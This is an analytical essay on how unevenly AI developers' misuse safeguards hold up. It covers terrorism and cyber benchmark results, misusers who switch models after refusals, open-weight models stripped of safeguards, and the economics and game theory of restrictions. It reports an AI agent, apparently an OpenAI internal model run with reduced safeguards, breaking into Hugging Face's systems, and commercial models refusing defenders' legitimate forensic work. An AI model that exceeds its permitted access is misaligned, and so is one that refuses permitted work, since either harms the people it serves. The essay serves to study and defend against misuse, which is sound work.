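The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark of July 2026 compared 27 models by grading nearly 2,500 of their responses to requests for help with terrorism. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* presents it as the first test built specifically for terrorist and violent extremist misuse. About a third of the responses gave more help with making a weapon or planning an attack than an ordinary web search would.

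The models refused outright in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they warned that the request was dangerous but answered it anyway. Counting those warnings as refusals would make the models seem much safer than they are.

Both the open-weight and the hosted models included some from careful developers and some from careless ones. The two safest models in the benchmark were Claude, which is hosted, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. MiniMax, from China, was nearly as safe. But only four of the 27 models were hosted, so the benchmark is weak evidence about how the two groups compare in general.

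Safeguards also varied by subject. The models refused around 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security (avoiding detection) and about getting AI agents to plan or act on their own. The easiest model to misuse may therefore change from one stage of a plot to the next.

The average rate at which the models helped doesn't measure how often real misusers succeed. It counts every model equally, whether a model has millions of users or hardly any. The testers also asked each question only once, and a user who kept asking would probably get more help.

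People who can try several models have a better chance of getting help than the average for a single model suggests. If every model had an independent one-in-three chance of helping, someone who tried three would have about a 70% chance of getting help from at least one. The true chance is probably lower, because developers tend to block the same obvious requests, so someone refused by one model is more likely to be refused by the next.

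Two of the 27 models were open-weight models whose safeguards had been removed by third parties. One complied with 89% of requests and the other with all of them. Stricter rules at other companies can still help, because models without safeguards may be less capable or harder to run, and because some misusers don't know about them. If willingness to help were all that mattered, the world's lowest safeguard would already be close to zero, and stricter rules elsewhere would achieve nothing.

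Some sellers cater to misusers. Google, which tracks advertisements on underground forums, reports that the market for illicit AI tools matured in 2025, with several products for phishing, writing malware and finding software flaws. Google thinks this has made it easier for attackers with little skill or money to get started. Advertisements are weak evidence of quality, though, and the fake Claude service shows that buyers don't always get what was advertised.

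FAR.AI, an American research nonprofit, estimated in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the cost of defeating safeguards varied more than a hundredfold among four leading models.

A model can also be strict in one respect and lax in another. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American comparison models and allowed it to help develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. But it seemed to resist attempts to get round its safeguards better than other Chinese open-weight models did. That resistance protects the public only while someone other than the misuser hosts the model.

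### How capable the permissive models are

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how much a permissive model could do in the summer of 2026. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested it that July, shortly before its planned release as an open-weight model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out cyberattacks.

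One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. GLM-5.2, which was the best open-weight model for cyberattacks in June, reached step 11.

By this measure, Kimi K3 was about 60% as useful as the best American models. But a hacker who gets halfway through a network may not have reached anything worth stealing. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models completed it in six and seven. For someone who needs the whole attack to work, Kimi K3 is therefore about one-seventh as useful as the best model.

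In a second test, the models tried to write exploits for 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The most serious exploits let an attacker run any code on the target's machine. The best models wrote one in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. Judging by this test, Kimi K3 would have been no use to an attacker who needed such an exploit.

These three measures give very different results for the hundred people in the earlier example. Suppose Kimi K3 costs 10 to misuse and no other model is worth its cost. If Kimi K3 is 60% as useful as the best model, 83 of the people would gain from misusing it. If it is one-seventh as useful, 30 would gain, and if it is no use, nobody would. The protection that careful developers provide therefore depends heavily on what the attacker is trying to do.

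The true gap in the network test could be larger or smaller than the measured one, because one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. Attackers can also retry. At a 10% chance per attempt, ten independent attempts would give them a 65% chance of at least one success. In the simulation, failed attempts had no consequences because nobody was defending the network and alerts carried no penalty. A real company might notice the first failure and shut the attacker out, which would make a reliable model more valuable.

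UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American companies' outer layers of safeguards to measure what the models could do. Customers use versions that have those safeguards, so the 28.5-step figure measures how useful the models' help is but doesn't measure how hard it would be to get. For a hacker who can't get past the American safeguards, Kimi K3, at 17 steps, may be the most useful model available.

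The security company Irregular found a similar pattern in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. On one set of challenges, GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages of an attack but solved none of the challenges, while Kimi K3 got meaningfully further. On a harder set, Kimi K3 made progress but had no verified solutions. A model can therefore be capable enough for one task but not for another.

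Even a model that is free to download costs money to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, so misusers have to rent powerful machines or find a company that hosts it. The hosting company can watch for misuse, much as the developer could have, but it may choose not to.

### What misusers did after a refusal or a ban

Threat reports from AI companies describe people who moved between models, but rarely show why. The clearest case is the platform for life scientists that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. Its developer could have sent all the scientists' work to the more permissive model, but went to considerable trouble to regain access to Claude after Anthropic's bans. This suggests the developer thought access was worth the trouble for the work Claude would still do. The platform chose a model for each request, as we would expect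 from the example of the hundred people if each request counted as a separate task.

The bird flu researcher whom Anthropic's classifiers confined to weaker models also switched models, but within the same company. After Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4, the researcher continued with Claude Haiku 4.5, another weak model. Anthropic could not see whether the researcher was also using other companies' models.

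Another researcher used Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, to draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The proposed project would study orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Its stated aim was to weaken the virus, and Anthropic's classifiers didn't block the work. Because the model didn't refuse, the case shows demand for a capable model rather than switching between models to avoid refusals.

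A misuser banned by one company may also turn up later on another company's model. In 2024, OpenAI shut down an influence operation it called A2Z, and the following year Anthropic exposed an operation on Claude by the same actor. OpenAI calls this a striking example of how misusers can switch between models. The timing is consistent with the ban causing the move, but the actor might have used both models all along and been caught at different times.

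A case from Kenya has the same ambiguity. OpenAI told Anthropic about repeat offenders on its platform, and Anthropic then investigated and found someone using Claude to write batches of fake grassroots political posts. The tip shows how companies can help each other find misuse that moves across platforms, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI's bans sent anyone to Claude.

About two weeks after the refusal, the user brought ChatGPT a progress report on the campaign against Sanae Takaichi. The report followed the original plan closely but left out one of the six themes. OpenAI found an account that had posted five cartoons under the campaign's hashtag, four of them labelled as AI-generated. They did not appear to come from OpenAI's models, so another company's tool probably made some of them. But nobody knows what replaced ChatGPT for the planning. The staff may have used a Chinese model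 or written the plan themselves.

### Using several models at once

Some people use several models together instead of switching from one to another. A Russian influence operation used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed meant for other companies' video models. A group that sent phishing emails in several languages used ChatGPT to look into automating more of its work with DeepSeek, though OpenAI couldn't tell whether the group did so.

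Surveillance and weapons developers have combined hosted and local models in a similar way. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on local models, so Anthropic's ban ended Claude's engineering help to the consultant but did not shut down the system. A researcher linked to Chinese military institutions used Claude to write software for planning attacks on air defences, and connected the software to a model on an internal network.

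In these cases the local model was a complement to Claude. A safeguard that stopped Claude from doing the engineering might have prevented the whole project if no other available model could do that part. Once the engineering was finished, the same safeguard would have achieved little.

### Misusers who stayed with a stricter model

Many misusers stayed with a company that was trying to stop them. One person in Bangladesh went through 29 Claude accounts while mass-producing fake news for rural audiences. Plenty of other models could have written such stories, but this person had already built an automated system around Claude and probably found it easier to open another account than to rebuild the system.

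OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups that probably worked from China and used ChatGPT to produce posts about American AI and technology policy. They had to get around OpenAI's block on users in China, although Chinese models were easily available. ChatGPT also refused one group's request to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident. OpenAI says it can't determine why the groups chose an American model. They may have expected better English or better cartoons, or the staff may have liked ChatGPT.

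Some people will work hard to get access to a more capable model. A Russian-speaking thief attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude, all of which failed. Few people would go to that much trouble for a model no better than those already on sale.

Other misusers changed their requests. A Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the propagandist settled for a story that relied on anonymous sources. As far as Anthropic could see, the propagandist did not take the original request to another model. The refusal may have spared the people who would have been named.

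With one exception, none of the misuse in Anthropic's report involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, which have stricter safeguards. Those safeguards may have kept misusers away or pushed them to weaker models. But Fable and Mythos are also newer, so they had less time to attract misusers during the period the report covers, December 2025 to August 2026.

Tech Against Terrorism has also counted more than 30 real plots or attacks in which people used AI as an operational assistant. They involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths, though the count doesn't show that anyone would have survived without the AI. The variety of tools suggests that attackers don't all end up using the same permissive supplier. Some may have picked the model that was easiest to misuse, and others may have used the chatbot already on their phones.

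### Why these findings don't measure switching

Uneven safeguards show that switching is possible. They do not measure how often it happens.

The substitution rate has three parts. Tests of safeguards help to estimate f, the share of searchers who find another route, because they show how likely another model is to comply with a request. Tests of capability help to estimate q, the relative harm done by the new route. Neither kind of test measures s, the share of blocked people who look for another route at all, because the researchers asking the questions have already decided to try every model.

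*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* assumes that an attacker will probably try several models if one refuses. That is plausible for a determined attacker, but someone who asks about explosives in a moment of anger may well stop at the first refusal.

The capability tests can put a rough ceiling on the substitution rate for some tasks. Suppose everyone refused by the best American models switched to Kimi K3. If harm rose in proportion to the steps completed in the network attack, q would be about 0.6, so the substitution rate could not exceed about 60%. That ceiling would be lower if only complete attacks did harm. For fake news stories, a cheap model may do almost as well as an expensive one, so the rate could be anywhere from zero to nearly 100%.

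Threat reports can't fill the gap, because each company sees only its own users and can't distinguish someone who moves to another company from someone who gives up. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says its cases are notable rather than typical. This selection could exaggerate switching, because an elaborate scheme to get round refusals makes an interesting case. The reports could also miss a great deal of switching, because people who move to a model on their own computer leave no trace.

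### Data that would help

Companies could start by publishing the number of people they block rather than the number of requests, since a hundred blocked requests could come from one persistent user or from a hundred users who each tried once and left. They could also report how many of those people try again, change their request or stop using the service. The number of people blocked would provide the total needed to calculate any switching rate, though these figures would not show where people went after they left.

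AI companies could check whether people banned by one company had recently opened accounts at another. An independent body could compare encrypted account details and report only the totals, so that no company learned about another's innocent customers. People who used different details for each account would not be counted, so the totals would be minimums.

Researchers can also measure switching when a company changes its safeguards. Suppose one company tightens its biology filter and blocks 1,000 people a month who would previously have received answers. At a rival that has changed nothing, the number of people making such requests rises from 200 to 520, while other categories of misuse grow by 10%. Ordinary growth would have brought the 200 to 220. The other 300 may be people the first company blocked, which would mean that 30% of those blocked moved to the rival. News of an outbreak,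 for example, could also have increased interest in biology, so researchers would need to compare several such changes at different companies.

Researchers could measure s and f more directly by giving volunteers a harmless task that some models refuse by mistake, then recording who gives up, who rewords the request and who tries another model. These volunteers may behave differently from terrorists, who have more to gain from success and more to lose if someone notices them, so the results would be most relevant to casual misusers.

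When police investigate a real plot, a seized phone or computer may show which models the suspect tried, in what order, what each one refused and what the suspect did next. Tech Against Terrorism or a government agency could collect these histories in a standard form and have specialists judge whether the later models gave better or worse help than the first would have given. The sample would be small and limited to people who were caught, but it could include models that ran on the suspect's own machine, which no AI company would see.

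## How long restrictions delay misuse, and what the delay can be used for

A careful developer's refusals prevent more harm when permissive models are further behind its own. But any lead is temporary. Once one company has shown that an AI model can do something dangerous, others learn to build models that can do it too, and the cost of building them tends to fall.

Each new developer with a dangerous capability is another possible weak link. Suppose each has a 10% chance of releasing the capability without adequate safeguards, whatever the others do. With three developers, the chance that at least one does so is 27%. With ten it is 65%, and with twenty it is 88%. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that a company can freely publish a model that another company would consider too dangerous to release with open weights.

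### How quickly others catch up

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the lowest cost of running a model that reaches a given score on a benchmark test falls about 13-fold each year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did as well for $0.0004. The rate of decline is about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score and slows to 4.7-fold two years later.

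This estimate covers the cost of using a model, not of building one, so it is better evidence about what misusers would spend than about how many companies will be able to develop such models.

Other measurements show a much slower decline. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used 21,024 posted prices to estimate that what customers pay for a constant level of quality roughly halved each year. The price of a completed task stopped falling because newer models work through more intermediate steps. Roodman and Bye track the price of the cheapest adequate model, which a misuser can look for. But a cyberattack is a long task rather than a single test question, so Zhu's price per task matters too.

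Some open-weight models are cheap to use even for demanding work. In the tests behind AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Claude Opus 4.5 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved some hacking tasks every time. At advertised prices, those tasks cost $12.50 each with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 each with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The latest estimate puts open-weight models six to seven months behind in cyber capability. It comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and is based on GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model. In July 2026, AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The two estimates come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap has widened again. For capabilities in general, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

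One way to catch up is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists it among the routes to a restricted capability, along with theft, leaks, access through intermediaries and releases by competitors. A company that keeps its parameters secret still sends answers to every customer, so it can't completely prevent distillation while it sells access. The distilled model also lacks the original developer's filters and account checks.

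Not everyone has the hardware to run the best open-weight models as soon as they appear. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3, which still trailed the best American models in tests by UK AISI and CAISI. According to Epoch AI, the best models that run on a single consumer graphics card trail the frontier by up to a year.

### Why controls weaken even if policy stays the same

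*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), written for RAND, an American research organisation, sets out a framework based on each actor's own choice. An actor has a reason to acquire a capability if it is worth more to them than it costs, so more actors have a reason as the cost falls. The authorities will tolerate access by only some of these actors and must hold back the rest. As the number they must hold back grows, the burden of enforcement increases, and controls can weaken even if nobody changes them.

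Suppose ten actors would pay at least $100 million for a capability, a hundred would pay at least $10 million, and a thousand would pay at least $1 million. The authorities tolerate five actors having it and can spend $50 million a year on stopping the others, at $1 million each. The capability costs $100 million at first, and each year its cost falls to a third of the previous year's.

| Years since the start | Cost of the capability | Actors who want it | Actors to stop | Yearly cost of enforcement |
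|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | $100 million | 10 | 5 | $5 million |
| **1** | $33 million | 30 | 25 | $25 million |
| **2** | $11 million | 90 | 85 | $85 million |
| **3** | $4 million | 270 | 265 | $265 million |

These figures are invented, but they show how quickly a budget can become inadequate. The budget here is ample in the first year and too small by about halfway through the second.

Export controls or rules for cloud companies can make the capability more expensive to acquire. If they triple its cost, the authorities gain exactly one year. In general, if controls multiply the cost by m and progress divides it by g each year, the time gained in years is

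ln(m) / ln(g)

If acquisition costs fell 13-fold a year, tripling them would delay misuse by about five months. If they halved each year, the delay would be about 19 months. Neither Roodman and Bye nor Zhu measured the cost of acquiring a dangerous capability, so the true delay could lie outside this range.

Higher costs also deter only actors who already found the capability barely worth buying. A state that values it at $500 million will still buy it at $300 million.

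Cheaper enforcement can make the delay longer. If a few cloud companies could check their customers automatically, at a fixed cost of $20 million a year plus $100,000 per actor, the same $50 million budget would be enough for just over three years.

Sytsma concludes that controls fail only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. One plausible reading is that demand must outgrow the access the authorities tolerate, the burden of enforcement must rise as the gap between the two widens, and that burden must exceed what the authorities can sustain. If the cost in the example had stopped falling at $50 million, only twenty actors would have wanted the capability, and the authorities could have kept stopping fifteen of them indefinitely. Governments can do little about the long-run fall in costs, but they can choose enforcement methods that scale better and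 fund them better.

A more sceptical essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that three years of tightening American chip restrictions opened no lasting gap with China, and that the gap narrowed. The restrictions may still have delayed China, since the gap might have narrowed faster without them. But the narrowing is a reason to plan for when controls stop working.

### Whom a restriction delays

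Restrictions can also delay people who want to use a model for defence. Commey describes how, in July 2026, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. The company's staff wanted AI help to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial models they tried refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the staff used GLM-5.2 on their own machines. OpenAI later identified the main cause of the break-in as one of its internal research models, which it had been running with reduced safeguards.

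Commey's model compares how long a restriction delays each side. Skilled adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, get an adequate substitute for the restricted AI model at a random time, with a constant rate of λ_S per year. Defenders do so at a rate of λ_D. The average wait is 1/λ, and the chance that group i has a substitute within t years is

1 − e^(−λ_i·t)

For illustration, Commey sets λ_S at 0.95 and λ_D at 0.70, which gives average waits of about 13 months for adversaries and 17 months for defenders.

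When a group has several independent routes to a substitute, its total rate is the sum of the rates for each route. Suppose the adversaries' total rate of 0.95 per year consists of 0.40 for distillation, 0.35 for foreign releases and 0.20 for theft. Stopping distillation completely would reduce the total to 0.55 and lengthen the average wait from 13 months to 22, which is a useful delay, although the other two routes would stay open.

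To compare the two groups over the long run, Commey adds up the time each can expect to have a substitute, and gives later years less weight by using a discount rate ρ. The total for group i is

λ_i / (ρ·(λ_i + ρ))

Expected access rises with λ_i, so a restriction gives adversaries more expected access than defenders exactly when λ_S > λ_D. With ρ = 0.35, adversaries can expect the equivalent of 2.09 years of access and defenders 1.90. This advantage is an average, and defenders would still have a 42% chance of getting a substitute first in any single case.

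### Why this is not an argument for release

Immediate release would give everyone access to the model, but some groups would gain more from it than others. With Commey's rates, the chances of having the capability one year later are:

| | With a restriction | With immediate release | Added by release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Skilled adversaries** | 61% | 100% | 39 points |
| **Defenders** | 50% | 100% | 50 points |
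| **Opportunists** | About 0% | 100% | About 100 points |

Releasing a model adds the most access for opportunists, people who would misuse a freely available model but have little means of finding a substitute for a restricted one. If there are many of them, the harm they do could outweigh the benefit of release to defenders, even though restricting the model would hardly stop a foreign intelligence service.

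Different rates can also reverse the order of the first two groups. If λ_S is 0.2 and λ_D is 1.5, release adds 82 percentage points to the adversaries' chance of access and only 22 to the defenders'. Even when adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do, they can gain more from open release, which is irreversible, if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

Commey compares four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open release with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, early access for defenders followed by open release in 31%, lasting restriction in 18%, and open release with minimal safeguards in 7%. These figures are shares of the combinations tried, not probabilities. Lasting restriction came out best in 32% of cases when Commey widened the ranges of the assumptions, and in 8% when they were narrowed.

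Commey assumes that skilled adversaries can remove the safeguards on an open-weight model. The safeguards still do well in this comparison because they deter some of the opportunists.

The analysis also makes the strong simplifying assumptions that the developer always keeps to its announced plan, that each group finds substitutes at a constant rate and independently of the other, and that a substitute is either fully adequate or useless. A strong open-weight release from a competitor would break the independence assumption, because it would reach adversaries and defenders on the same day. The important factor would then be how quickly each side could put the model to use.

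Nobody has measured λ_S or λ_D. The lag of open-weight models can't substitute for either, because a skilled group might steal a model long before an open one catches up, and a small hospital might need much longer to get an open model working.

Developers' preferences are a poor guide to the best policy. Commey notes that restriction protects a company's subscription income whether or not it delays attackers. Open release can undercut a competitor's product while the harm from misuse falls on other people.

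### A head start for defenders

A developer can also give chosen defenders early access before a wider release. They get a real head start only if they finish protecting their systems before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at rate μ and the early-access window lasts τ years, the chance of this is

μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)·τ))

The first part is the chance that defenders beat adversaries if the window never closes. The second part reduces that chance when the window is short.

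In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5), adversaries need three months (λ_S = 4), and the window lasts a year. The chance that defenders finish first is (0.5/4.5) × (1 − e^−4.5), or about 11%. A full year of exclusive access would therefore give defenders no head start in about eight cases out of nine.

Changing one number at a time shows what would help:

| Defenders' average time | Adversaries' average time | Window | Chance that defenders finish first |
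|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3 months | 1 year | 11% |
| 2 years | 3 months | Unlimited | 11% |
| 2 years | 6 months | 1 year | 18% |
| 1 year | 3 months | 1 year | 20% |
| 3 months | 3 months | 1 year | 50% |

In this case, a longer window barely helps defenders, because adversaries will usually have found a substitute before it closes. Halving the time defenders need nearly doubles their chance of finishing first. A developer that offers early access could therefore do more good by helping recipients test and install fixes than by postponing the public release.

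### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic held back its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network.

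On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. The period of exclusive access therefore lasted about two months. But Fable 5 had safeguards against misuse, so its release did not give attackers the same help that defenders had been getting. To get that help, an attacker who couldn't get past the safeguards would have to wait for an equally capable model without them.

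If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind, that date would fall around October or November. But in July, AISI warned that the lag it had measured did not predict whether open-weight models would match the unusually large jump made by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Suppose adversaries need six and a half months on average to find a substitute, and no unsafeguarded release comes sooner. An organisation that needs three months on average to fix its systems has a 68% chance of finishing first, while one that needs a year has a 35% chance. The organisations a developer picks for early access are likely to be among the quicker ones, and everyone else has to wait for the fixes to reach them.

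Defenders also have to keep up with new models. By December, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved AISI's hardest simulation in every run they completed. The simulated network had stronger security than the one Mythos Preview broke into, and the testers had not planted a way in. AISI had switched off both American models' safeguards, as it had in the tests of Kimi K3. Still, a company that spent the summer preparing for attacks at the level of Mythos Preview may have to start again.

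Defenders who rely on one hosted model risk losing access to it. In June, two of the most capable American models became unavailable worldwide for 18 days because of the US government (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

Finding flaws faster helps little if nobody has time to fix them. After a wave of critical disclosures in October 2026, Lambert (2026) judged in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that patching of the internet had sped up, but also pointed to reports that response teams were under strain. Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse the White House announced in July, may relieve some of this pressure. It checks and ranks flaws that people find with AI, then passes them to defenders in government and critical infrastructure. Commey notes that the announcement gives no figures on how quickly the flaws get fixed.

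### Defences that don't depend on every AI developer

Sytsma recommends using the delay from controls to build defences that act later on the path from an AI model to actual harm. An attacker may still need materials, equipment or a vulnerable target, and some of these may remain scarce after capable models become common. Such defences work whichever model the attacker used. But they are public goods too, and each of the three below combines a best-shot part with a part that depends on many people.

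| Defence | What one party can provide for everyone | What depends on many parties |
|---|---|---|
| **Software patches** | A working fix | Installing it on every affected machine |
| **Vaccines** | An effective vaccine | Vaccinating enough people in every country |
| **Screening of DNA orders** | A database of dangerous sequences and software to check orders | Checking orders at every supplier |

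One good patch can protect every user of a program, including those outside Project Glasswing, but only after someone installs it on their machines. Attackers can also use a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. Lee (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that an open-weight model could turn published fixes into working attacks before users received the update.

This explains much of a dispute in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. A critic replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both are partly right, because only one party has to invent a defence, but every hospital has to install it for itself.

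A hospital that is slow to update its software suffers when attackers get in, so it probably lacks the means to update rather than the motive. Help with updates would do more for it than fines. Automatic updates can remove many of these weak links at once because the software company does the work, but a faulty or malicious update could also reach every customer at once.

For vaccines, too, one laboratory's success can serve the whole world, but coverage works differently from installing patches. If each infected person would otherwise infect R others, an epidemic in an evenly mixed population stops growing once the immune share of the population reaches

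1 − 1/R

With R = 3, the herd immunity threshold is two-thirds. Within a country, vaccinations therefore add up, and a few refusals do not undo everyone else's protection. Between countries, the lowest coverage matters more, because a disease that keeps circulating in one place can return to others. Eradicating it requires success everywhere. A vaccine also comes too late for people who fall ill before it is ready, and how early its makers are warned depends on disease surveillance where the outbreak starts.

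Screening of DNA orders has a weakest-link problem much like that of AI safeguards. Companies that make synthetic DNA can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is, but a customer whom one company turns away can try another. A careless supplier also has less reason to improve than a hospital with outdated software, because the harm it causes falls mostly on strangers.

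DNA suppliers may still be easier to govern than AI developers. They need laboratories and have to ship a physical product, and their factories can't be copied digitally the way an AI model can. A government can make screening a condition of selling DNA in its territory, including for foreign companies. Screening becomes harder to enforce as more laboratories buy machines that make DNA on site, unless the manufacturers build screening into the machines. Research funders can also require the scientists they fund to buy only from suppliers that screen, which would take legitimate customers away from suppliers that don't.

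## What one company or country can achieve alone

Defences that work against every AI model take time to build. In the meantime, each developer has to decide how strict to make its own safeguards while its rivals do the same.

In an invented example that *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses to test AI models, the safety chief of a company called OrionAI is negotiating an informal standard against abuse with a competitor, NovaMind. If both are strict, both lose some lucrative but risky customers, and misuse falls sharply. If only OrionAI is strict, those customers go to NovaMind, which is OrionAI's worst result. If only OrionAI loosens its safeguards, it gets its best result, because it wins the customers while NovaMind still stops many criminals. If both loosen their safeguards, serious incidents and heavy regulation are likely, and both do worse than if both had been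 strict.

Let T be a company's payoff when it alone is loose, R its payoff when both are strict, P when both are loose, and S when it alone is strict. The example has the order

T > R > P > S

This is a Prisoners' Dilemma, since each company does better by loosening its safeguards, whatever its rival does. In an assurance game, P is still greater than S, so a company prefers to loosen if its rival does, but R is greater than T, so it prefers to be strict if its rival is. The earlier example in which misusers moved to whichever model had no safeguard was an assurance game.

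Researchers disagree about which game AI developers are playing. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, thinks the Prisoners' Dilemma is plausible for the most advanced AI but does not claim to have shown that it applies. He cites Katzke and Futerman, who argue that a race to superintelligence is an assurance problem, and a model by Abraham and colleagues in which either game can arise, depending on the parameter values. These researchers mostly write about races to build powerful AI, but the same comparison of payoffs applies to misuse safeguards.

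The OrionAI example can't settle the question, because an AI model wrote it to fit the Prisoners' Dilemma. Cobben and colleagues matched each risk involving several parties to an average of three different games. The example also gives two accounts of what happens when only one company is strict. Global risk stays high if that company is OrionAI, but if it is NovaMind, its safeguards block many criminals. If misusers move to the looser company, risk stays high in both cases, and loosening safeguards is less attractive than the example suggests.

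### Lost customers and shared blame

A simple model with two developers shows which facts matter. Let m be the yearly profit a strict developer gives up by turning away risky customers, and h the profit from other customers who leave it for a loose rival. A loose developer also bears a cost b of its own, such as fines, lawsuits and a worse reputation. Incidents bring regulation and public distrust on the whole industry, which costs each developer d_1 if one of them is loose and d_2 if both are.

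If we set R at zero, the other payoffs are

T = m + h − b − d_1

P = m − b − d_2

S = −h − d_1

Loosening therefore pays against a strict rival when

m + h > b + d_1

and against a loose rival when

m + h > b + d_2 − d_1

Suppose m is $4 million, h is $3 million and b is $2 million. The table shows one developer's results, in millions of dollars, for two levels of shared blame.

| | High shared blame (d_1 = 8, d_2 = 10) | Half as much (d_1 = 4, d_2 = 5) |
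|---|---|---|
| **Both strict (R)** | 0 | 0 |
| **Loose alone (T)** | −3 | 1 |
| **Both loose (P)** | −8 | −3 |
| **Strict alone (S)** | −11 | −7 |

When shared blame is high, the two developers face an assurance game, and each should be strict if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to be strict too. Halving the shared blame turns the game into a Prisoners' Dilemma. Stronger liability has the opposite effect. If b rises from 2 to 6 while shared blame stays high, a developer does better by being strict even if its rival is loose.

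An assurance game is possible here only if d_1 is more than half of d_2, so that one developer with loose safeguards does more than half the damage of two. This happens when misusers can easily switch models. Easy switching makes one developer's safeguards less useful on their own, but a developer that loosens its safeguards also can't count on its rival's to protect the industry from scandal.

The size of these quantities in practice is uncertain. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that the usual penalties for unsafe products are weaker for AI, because customers can't easily judge how safe a system is. Much of the harm also falls on people who never bought the product. Both points suggest a low b. But they treat companies as purely profit-seeking only as a worst case, since staff and investors often care about the effects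 of their work. They also warn that this assumption can become self-fulfilling.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes one way in which b may be higher than it looks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is describing his own strategy, but his account is believable because skilled researchers are scarce. It gives less reason to expect change from a company that recruits elsewhere or makes its money from customers whom others refuse.

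### Company policies that refer to rivals

Some developers' safety policies take rivals' behaviour into account. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework*, which covers the most serious risks from its models. Under the revised framework, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause that month. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach.

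There is a sound argument for such a clause. If everyone OpenAI refuses gets equally good help elsewhere, the refusals protect nobody and still inconvenience honest users. The clause also gives no company a reason to make its safeguards weaker than those of the laxest company, so it can't lead companies to keep weakening them endlessly.

But it could allow a large fall. In the weaker-link example, three developers had protection levels of 3, 5 and 8, and the world's protection was 4.6. If the strictest developer cuts its level to 3.1, just above the laxest, the world's protection falls to 3.5. If the middle one then does the same, it falls to 3.1. Each cut increases the risk, so a strict reading of OpenAI's third condition should forbid both. The cuts would be harmless only under the pure weakest-link rule. To justify a cut, OpenAI would therefore need good evidence that almost everyone it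 refuses succeeds elsewhere, and nobody has measured that. It would also be judging a question in which it has a commercial interest.

Judging a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what is already available, creates a further problem when each release raises the baseline for the next. Under a rule that lets each release add up to 5% to the existing risk, 15 releases can more than double the risk without any developer breaking the rule.

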